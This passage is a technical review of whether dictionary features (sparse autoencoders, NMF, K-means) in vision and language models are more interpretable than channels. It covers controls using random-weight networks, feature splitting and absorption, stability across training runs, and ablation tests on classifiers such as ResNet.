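The choice of layers to randomize also matters. A common check for heatmap explanations randomizes layers from the output backward. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that this changes some of the network's activation statistics only mildly, so it may be correct for the heatmaps to stay similar. For a dictionary, the check could be completely uninformative, because randomizing only the layers after the one it was trained on would leave its training data unchanged.

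### An untrained ResNet

Klindt and colleagues repeated their simulated forced-choice task, with the same three measures of similarity, on an untrained version of their CIFAR-10 network. The K-means directions already scored higher than the channels. The paper plots the results before and after training but doesn't give the size of either gap as a number, so we can't say what share of the advantage is due to training.

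Training changed what both channels and K-means directions responded to. Color predicted their responses well before training, and class labels became a better predictor afterward. But in the trained network, the directions' advantage over channels was largest for color similarity, which an untrained network already captures.

The two gaps also have different baselines. An untrained channel has random weights, so we would expect it to be little more interpretable than an arbitrary direction. Trained channels are a stronger baseline, at least in AlexNet, where they matched far more concepts than their random rotations did. The same lead over channels would therefore be more impressive after training than before.

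In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues ran a similar control for NMF. They applied their method to a ResNet50 with random weights and looked at the three most relevant directions for the class "chain saw". These mainly reflected the mix of colors in the image crops and differed drastically from the directions in a trained network. Fel and colleagues reasonably concluded that their method depends on what the network has learned. But they did not test channels or collect human ratings, and people might find a direction for orange-colored crops easy to recognize.

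### How random filters group similar images

A random filter still calculates a weighted sum of the pixels it covers, so similar patches produce similar outputs. Suppose a layer applies m filters whose weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/m. If W is the matrix of these weights, then for any two patches x and y,

E‖Wx − Wy‖² = ‖x − y‖²

On average, the filters preserve the squared distance between the patches. The ReLU distorts distances, but often too little to matter. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) tested a classifier that labels each handwritten digit by finding the most similar labelled examples. The classifier did almost equally well whether it compared raw pixels or the outputs of a random two-layer network.

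Klindt and colleagues also averaged each channel over all positions, which makes color more prominent. In a first layer, if we ignore the borders of the image, a filter's average output before the ReLU is

Σ_c (Σ_δ w_cδ) x̄_c

where x̄_c is the image's average amount of red, green or blue, and w_cδ is the filter's weight for that color at offset δ. The result depends only on the image's average color. Texture affects the average only because of the ReLU, which removes negative values before they can cancel positive ones. The layer that Klindt and colleagues studied comes after several ReLUs, so its averages contain more than color, but color is likely to remain prominent.

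This helps explain why clusters beat channels without training. If a random filter weights red and green equally, its strongest exemplars will include both red and green images. A second filter that responds only to green would tell them apart. K-means uses both filters at once, so its clusters can separate red images from green ones even in an untrained network.

### SAEs on random language models

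The most thorough controls of this kind were run on language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used another language model to describe 100 features from each SAE and then to predict, from the descriptions, which tokens activate each feature.

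In the largest model, scores for trained and random weights overlapped, but in the smallest, random weights scored lower. Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to near chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores regardless of input.

The features themselves were different, however. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

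H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. H is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, H rose with depth. With random weights it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, which suggests that many of these features responded to just one or a few tokens. A feature that only responds to the word "file" is very easy to describe, but it tells us nothing about what the model learned.

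Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. The SAE found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. Color may play the same role in images, since it is present in the input, survives random weights and is easy to recognize.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure in their input. If an input is a sparse combination of patterns, x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the sparse code z stays the same, so an SAE may be able to find it. Photographs probably have this structure too. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field showed that sparse coding of visual input could explain the response patterns of simple cells in the visual cortex. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random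 network with a ReLU can make data look sparser than it was.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. They tested one version with fixed random directions, one with a fixed random encoder, and one whose directions started out random and could move only while their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or higher.

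For the interpretability score, a language model described a feature and then predicted which of 100 passages would activate it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. With the BatchTopK type of SAE, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the version with restricted directions scored 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). Korznikov and colleagues also compared the versions on three other measures:

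| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Restricted directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract says the baselines match trained SAEs, but that comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across all the models and SAE types in the paper's detailed tables, the trained SAE was significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30. It explained significantly more variance in all 30.

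The SAE with restricted directions is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these SAEs have almost no chance of representing a given direction exactly, but a similarity of 0.6 may be useful.

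More importantly, the encoder in this version was trained, and the interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, not on its direction. The version with a random encoder is therefore the more relevant control, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The results show that a feature can score well even if its direction is partly random, but not that a random activation rule does as well as a learned one.

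Korznikov and colleagues also looked at images, using SAEs for CLIP, a vision transformer. They compared exemplars from trained SAEs with those from SAEs with random weights, at several levels of activation, but gave no scores. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer, while many in the other two remained ambiguous.

### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, then checked how many of the true directions it found.

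When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) found almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 directions, where a direction counts as found if a feature has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

In a more realistic version, the most common directions were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, and the other three found 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common.

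An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still miss most directions. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reduce its error considerably by representing those well and approximating the rest with mixtures.

The dictionaries for InceptionV1 may have had an easier task than those tested by Korznikov and colleagues, who used 32 features per dimension and note that recovery is easier with about two. Gorton and Bozoukov used 2 to 16 per channel. Gorton's SAEs also had an L1 penalty, which Korznikov and colleagues did not include in their test. In separate tests on artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs with this penalty recovered the true directions almost perfectly if the dictionary was large enough and the penalty was in the right range. However, patterns in photographs are correlated, while those in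 the test by Korznikov and colleagues were independent, and this difference could make real dictionaries worse.

### Weak scores and real structure

If trained and random versions get the same score, the score may be missing a real difference between them. Two features can be equally easy to describe even if one responds to a single word and the other to an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues say their results don't imply that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. Korznikov and colleagues present theirs as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

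We could get around the problem with the independent check that Bricken and colleagues proposed, which is to measure a feature's effect on the network's output. In an image classifier, we could test whether a feature that appears to detect dog snouts raises the scores of dog classes.

Untrained networks are also a demanding control because they retain a lot of information about images. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) found that a decoder could reconstruct images more accurately from an untrained classifier's layers than from a trained one's, presumably because training discards details irrelevant to classification. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that explanations of a random network can therefore contain information. They only need to change when the network does, as the NMF directions in *CRAFT* did.

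How much the untrained-network control matters depends on what "more interpretable" means. If it means only that people can recognize a pattern in a feature's exemplars, a color feature in an untrained network counts as a success. If it means that the dictionary has separated patterns the network learned to represent, the dictionary's lead over channels in the untrained ResNet is a serious problem.

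### Controls that are missing for image classifiers

No published study appears to have asked people to compare channels with dictionary features in an untrained convolutional network, or to have tested SAEs with frozen random parts on a convolutional classifier. Some work comes close. Filus and Pokuciński tracked monosemanticity scores while training SAEs, including on a convolutional network, but no part of those SAEs stayed random. Zhou and colleagues followed AlexNet's channels during training and saw two of them detect roads before they detected cars and airplanes, but they did not train dictionaries. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* included a control with uninformative references, which changed the images but still used a trained network.

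The most useful next step would be to repeat Colin and colleagues' experiment on a ResNet50 with shuffled weights, using the same procedure to choose directions and images. Shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, as Bricken and colleagues did, changes the arrangement of the weights but not their values. If people still did 4 to 9 points better with NMF directions than with channels, we could not attribute the advantage in the trained network to anything it had learned.

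## Does a coherent feature stand for one thing?

A coherent feature doesn't necessarily stand for one thing. Its exemplars may look alike because it responds to a single pattern that the network represents, or because it covers such a narrow range of images that they could hardly look different. Ratings and similarity scores can't distinguish these cases. It can help to check whether separately trained dictionaries contain the same feature, whether the feature is active wherever its pattern occurs, and how the network's output changes when the feature is removed. In the few studies that apply such checks to vision models, some dictionary features do well on them, but many don't.

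### How narrow features gain coherence

Suppose a dictionary has one feature for dogs, active on 100 photographs, 20 of each of five breeds. If two photographs of the same breed have a similarity of 0.8 and two of different breeds have a similarity of 0.4, the feature's score, which is the average over all pairs, is 0.48. A larger dictionary might replace this feature with five, one per breed, and each would score 0.8. The score rises by two thirds, although the original feature was not polysemantic.

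Researchers call this feature splitting. Whether it is a mistake depends on the network. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, so separating breeds in a late layer helps with classification, and breed features there may be units the network uses. But if all later weights treat the five breeds alike, the dictionary has divided one feature into five.

Absorption is a related problem in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one fires. Suppose an ordinary dog has the activation vector (1, 0) in a two-channel layer, and a poodle's curls add 1 to the second channel, giving (1, 1). One dictionary has a direction for dogs, (1, 0), and one for curls, (0, 1). Another keeps the dog direction but replaces curls with a direction for whole poodles, (0.71, 0.71). Both reconstruct every photograph exactly:

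| | Dog and curls | Dog and whole poodle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activities on an ordinary dog | dog 1 | dog 1 |
| Activities on a poodle | dog 1, curls 1 | poodle 1.41 |
| Sum of activities over 80 ordinary dogs and 20 poodles | 120 | 108 |
| Share of all dogs that activate the dog feature | 100% | 80% |

As with the car grille, both an L1 penalty and TopK with k = 1 favor the second dictionary, which needs only one feature for a poodle. The encoder can switch the dog feature off for poodles by computing ReLU(channel 1 − channel 2), which is 1 for an ordinary dog and 0 for a poodle. The feature now means "dog, but not a poodle", but its exemplars are all dogs, and a person who called it a dog detector would do very well on a forced-choice task.

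The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty only because curls never appear without a dog in this dataset. If the dataset also had curly sheep at (0, 1), that dictionary would need a third feature to represent them.

### Do separate training runs find the same features?

If a feature belongs to the network, an SAE that starts from different random weights should find it too. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this on several vision models, training each dictionary four times. Their models include ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. They paired the directions of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that make the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

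S = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ · d′ᵢ

where d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a vision transformer, S was about 0.5. Fel and colleagues read this as roughly half the concepts surviving a rerun, but S would also be 0.5 if every direction had a partner 60 degrees away. They give one example in which the second most important feature for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58 to its counterpart in another run.

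Older methods related to NMF were more stable in the same study, though they reconstructed activations less accurately. This is mildly encouraging for the NMF directions that people judged in ResNet50 and VGG16. But non-negative directions tend to be similar even when they are unrelated. Two 512-channel directions filled with the absolute values of random normal numbers have a cosine similarity of about 0.64, so a high S is weaker evidence of stability for NMF than for SAEs.

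Fel and colleagues also proposed a more stable SAE, in which each direction is a weighted average of real activation vectors, with a small correction in one version. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the reported stability to the runs' shared starting directions. The dictionaries were identical before training began, so their agreement afterward was not informative. In their tests on a small language model, when runs started from different random points, the constrained dictionaries ended up further apart than ordinary TopK ones (average distances of about 0.35 and 0.17).

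The amount of training data matters as well, at least in language models. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activation vectors with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both matched the same reference feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

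| SAE for Gemma-2-2B | 5 million vectors | 25 million | 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| L1 penalty | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, and more data did not consistently improve scores for how well a language model could describe the features. Two dictionaries can therefore have features that are about equally easy to describe but mostly different. In one matched pair, the small-sample feature responded to medical words, while its match responded to mathematical expressions and code.

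Even these figures may be higher than independent runs would produce. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. A shortage of data is less of a concern for Gorton's InceptionV1 dictionaries, which were trained on far more vectors, although these came from repeated passes over the same photographs.

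Sparsity may matter even more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable after a billion training tokens when 64 could be active at once. The share fell to about 56% when 128 could be active, and to nearly zero when 256 could.

An unstable feature may still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable one has little effect. But the unstable features tend to fall within low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs. Suppose a pattern varies within a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another at 45 and 135 degrees. Every feature is then 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart, although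 both dictionaries have found the same plane. InceptionV1's curve detectors could behave like this if orientation is a continuous variable there, as Fel and colleagues have argued.

Features with similar directions can also do different things, because they may be active in different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when one removes them. For a feature in one SAE and its partner in another, Li subtracted each from the layer in turn and recorded the changes in the network's output, δ and δ′. A pair passed if

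‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where both norms cover all the test images. A partner with the same effect at half the strength just passes. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, all with vision transformers:

| Network and layer | Features active per patch | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
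| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 76 | 70% | 58% |

In each setting, all 3,200 pairs that used an SAE with random directions failed. All 4,608 pairs that Li made by shuffling the partners also failed, so the matches are clearly not an accident. But the difference between 12% and 70% means we can say little about SAE features in general, and the settings differ in too many ways to attribute it to sparsity alone. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions and encoder weights still failed.

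### Is the feature active whenever its pattern is present?

Exemplars cannot show what a feature misses, so testing whether it covers a whole concept requires labels. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and compare it with the set that activates a feature. In an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature for tokens beginning with "s" that misses 682 of them. Of these, 306 activated a feature for "st" instead.

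This resembles the poodle example, except that the "st" feature also responds to "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s". For features that absorb part of a letter, about half of the tokens they respond to don't begin with that letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, neither of which matches the human label. On this view, the "s" feature is closer to "s near the start" than to "begins with s".

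Allowing more features to be active at once made the parent feature more likely to be active when its child was. The probability rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99, but by the last stage the features had become polysemantic. More data does not reliably reduce absorption either, since Ghosh and colleagues often found less of it in SAEs trained on small samples than in their reference.

On images, a feature could be too broad as well as incomplete. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on whole-image descriptions from DINOv3 for ten ImageNet classes, rather than on a layer of a convolutional classifier. In one SAE with an L1 penalty, the best single feature for tench, a kind of fish, had an F₁ score of 0.45. Counting an image as a tench only if five features were active together raised the score to 0.77. Requiring more features can only remove images from the set, so the single feature must have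 been active on many photographs of other things.

A feature with a high F₁ can also have a systematic gap. The dog feature that ignores poodles is active on 80 of 100 dogs and on nothing else, so its F₁ is 0.89. Knowing which dogs it misses is more useful than knowing the score. A low F₁ for tench is not always a fault, because a feature for fish scales should also respond to other fish and should be inactive when a photograph hides the tench's body.

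### What changes when a feature is removed?

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, tested the effect of dictionary features on a convolutional classifier. Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on the 512 channel averages that feed the final classification layer. For each class, Flovik picked out the feature with the strongest average activity and then weakened the channels that make up its direction:

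w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from channel j to class i, cⱼ is the feature's weight on that channel, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 2, a channel with cⱼ = 0.4 keeps 20% of its influence, while one with cⱼ = 0.1 keeps 80%.

Suppressing the "Church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. The strongest exemplars of a tower feature included churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes, but suppressing it lowered accuracy only on petrol pumps and left churches largely unaffected. Someone who had seen only the exemplars would probably have expected accuracy to fall on both classes. Flovik suggests that the network can also recognize churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass.

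These results show that the features affect the output, but are weak evidence that each feature stands for a single thing. The layer feeds directly into the classifier, so we would expect its main features to resemble classes. Flovik also got nearly the same result for churches using one photograph and no dictionary, by adapting ROME, a method for editing language models. The comparisons did not include suppressing the single channel most associated with churches.

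Ten SAEs with different random seeds learned different sets of features, but suppressing each one's main church feature had almost the same effect. When Flovik repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the features overlapped more and strong edits did more damage to other classes. One feature responded to babies, boys and girls, so it is not specific to any one class, but it could be a feature for children.

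Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, built the effect on the output into the dictionary itself. For 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they calculated how much each channel in various layers of ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the network's top class. The simplest version multiplies a channel's activation h by the slope of the class score y:

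contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

A channel with activation 5 and slope 0 contributes nothing, while one with activation 1 and slope 2 contributes 2. The main experiments used a more reliable version that averages the slopes over ten steps between a baseline image and the photograph. Melander and colleagues then trained one SAE on the contributions and another on ordinary activations. The SAEs' reconstructions explained 85% and 84% of the variance in their data.

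For each class, they found the dictionary feature whose activity best tracked the class and identified the channels with the largest weights in that feature's direction. They then removed either these channels or all the others. For the "black widow" class, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best contribution features, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely intact. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify only black widows.

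Across classes, the contribution SAE identified the necessary channels more reliably than the activation SAE, and removing fewer of them was enough. This is partly because its training data already included each channel's effect on the output. But Gorton, Bozoukov and most others train SAEs on activations, so the result casts doubt on whether their features are the best guide to what the network uses. Colin and colleagues similarly found that ResNet50 was no more sensitive to NMF directions than to channels, although people recognized the directions more easily.

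The removal test compares two kinds of SAE, not dictionary features with single channels. It also removes whole channels, including anything else they encode. Melander and colleagues report almost identical results across random seeds, but only for the sum of all features related to a class, so individual features may still have varied. Dictionaries with five times as many features as channels produced more class-related features than smaller dictionaries did, but the sum of those features tracked the classes no better. The extra features were probably redundant, as we would expect from feature splitting.

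### Splitting a channel by its inputs

One can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic channel without learning a dictionary for the whole layer. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that different earlier channels drive each meaning. They studied the second-to-last layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each of the 100 images that most activate channel k, they calculated how much every channel i in the layer before had driven it:

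Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where A is a channel's activation. They then used K-means to sort the images into two groups with similar lists of R values. One channel split into lipsticks and boars, for example.

Grouping images by the layer's activation vectors works less well, because those vectors describe everything in the image. For example, one channel responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its images may also contain boats or airplanes, which change the activation vector but have little to do with why the channel fired. Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the channel and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Their groups were more distinct than those based on activations, and almost as distinct as those from running DINOv2 on the crops.

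No people took part in this evaluation. K-means always returns two groups, even for a monosemantic channel, and two halves of a varied set will usually look more coherent than the whole, much as features for single breeds look more coherent than a feature for dogs. The comparison with activation-based groups is therefore more informative than the improvement over the original channel.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) looked for channels in ResNet-50 that matter to two classes but get their input from different earlier channels for each class. They then split these into separate channels within the network itself. For example, channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its average inputs for the two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.47, just below the cutoff of 0.5.

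One method replaces a channel that responds to both cauliflowers and clocks with three copies. The first leaves out the inputs specific to cauliflowers, the second leaves out those specific to clocks, and the third keeps only the shared inputs. Adding the first two and subtracting the third recovers the original activation. For example, if a clock photograph contributes 0.8 through clock-specific inputs and 0.2 through shared inputs, the copies have activations of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, which combine to give 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. The network's predictions stay the same, whereas replacing a layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually changes them somewhat.

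Hesse and colleagues tested all the channels that met their criteria on new images of the two classes concerned. These are the average activations relative to the original channel:

| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Shared inputs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The separation is clean, but the test covers only the two classes that guided the split. If channel 1660 also responded to a third pattern, one of its replacements could still be polysemantic.

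The main experiments in these two studies do not include SAEs, although Hesse and colleagues object that SAEs only approximate the original network. Splitting channels can't reunite a pattern spread over several of them. In the layer with snouts, grilles and bark, splitting the first channel gives a snout unit and a grille unit, and splitting the second gives another grille unit and a bark unit. A good dictionary would need only one feature for grilles.

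Examining a feature's inputs still helps in judging dictionaries, because it provides evidence that doesn't depend on whether images look alike. If two breed features draw on the same earlier channels in the same proportions, they are probably a single dog feature that the dictionary has split. If their inputs differ, the network at least computes them differently.

### Recovered features or tidy groups of images?

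The optimistic view is that a dictionary recovers features the network holds in superposition, and Li's results partly support it. Up to 70% of matched features had nearly the same effect on the output, while none did with random directions or shuffled partners. We would not expect this if SAEs only sorted images into arbitrary groups. The edits to ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 also show that SAEs can find combinations of channels that matter to particular classes.

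On a skeptical reading, a dictionary produces tidy groups because its training rewards them. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each type of SAE is built on assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK features can have more complicated boundaries, but TopK is built on the assumption that every concept needs the same number of features. In tests on artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions, and an SAE designed for such concepts found some of them.

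Zhang and colleagues give an example with artificial concepts in two dimensions. One concept was surrounded by others, so no straight line could separate it from them. The best single feature of an SAE with an L1 penalty reached an F₁ of 0.41 on this concept, while seven features together reached 0.89. The dictionary therefore contained information about the concept, but no single feature represented it.

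We can't decide between the two readings from stability alone, because separate runs of the same method share its biases. In the poodle example, every run uses the same training objective, which favors a dog feature that doesn't fire on poodles, so the incomplete feature could reappear each time with the same effect on the output. Korznikov and colleagues show with artificial data that SAEs can miss most of the true features and still reconstruct the data fairly well.

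Agreement between different methods would be stronger evidence, since an L1 penalty, TopK and NMF favor different solutions. One could check whether all three find the same two single-curve features in InceptionV1's double-curve channel, and whether different earlier channels drive each feature.
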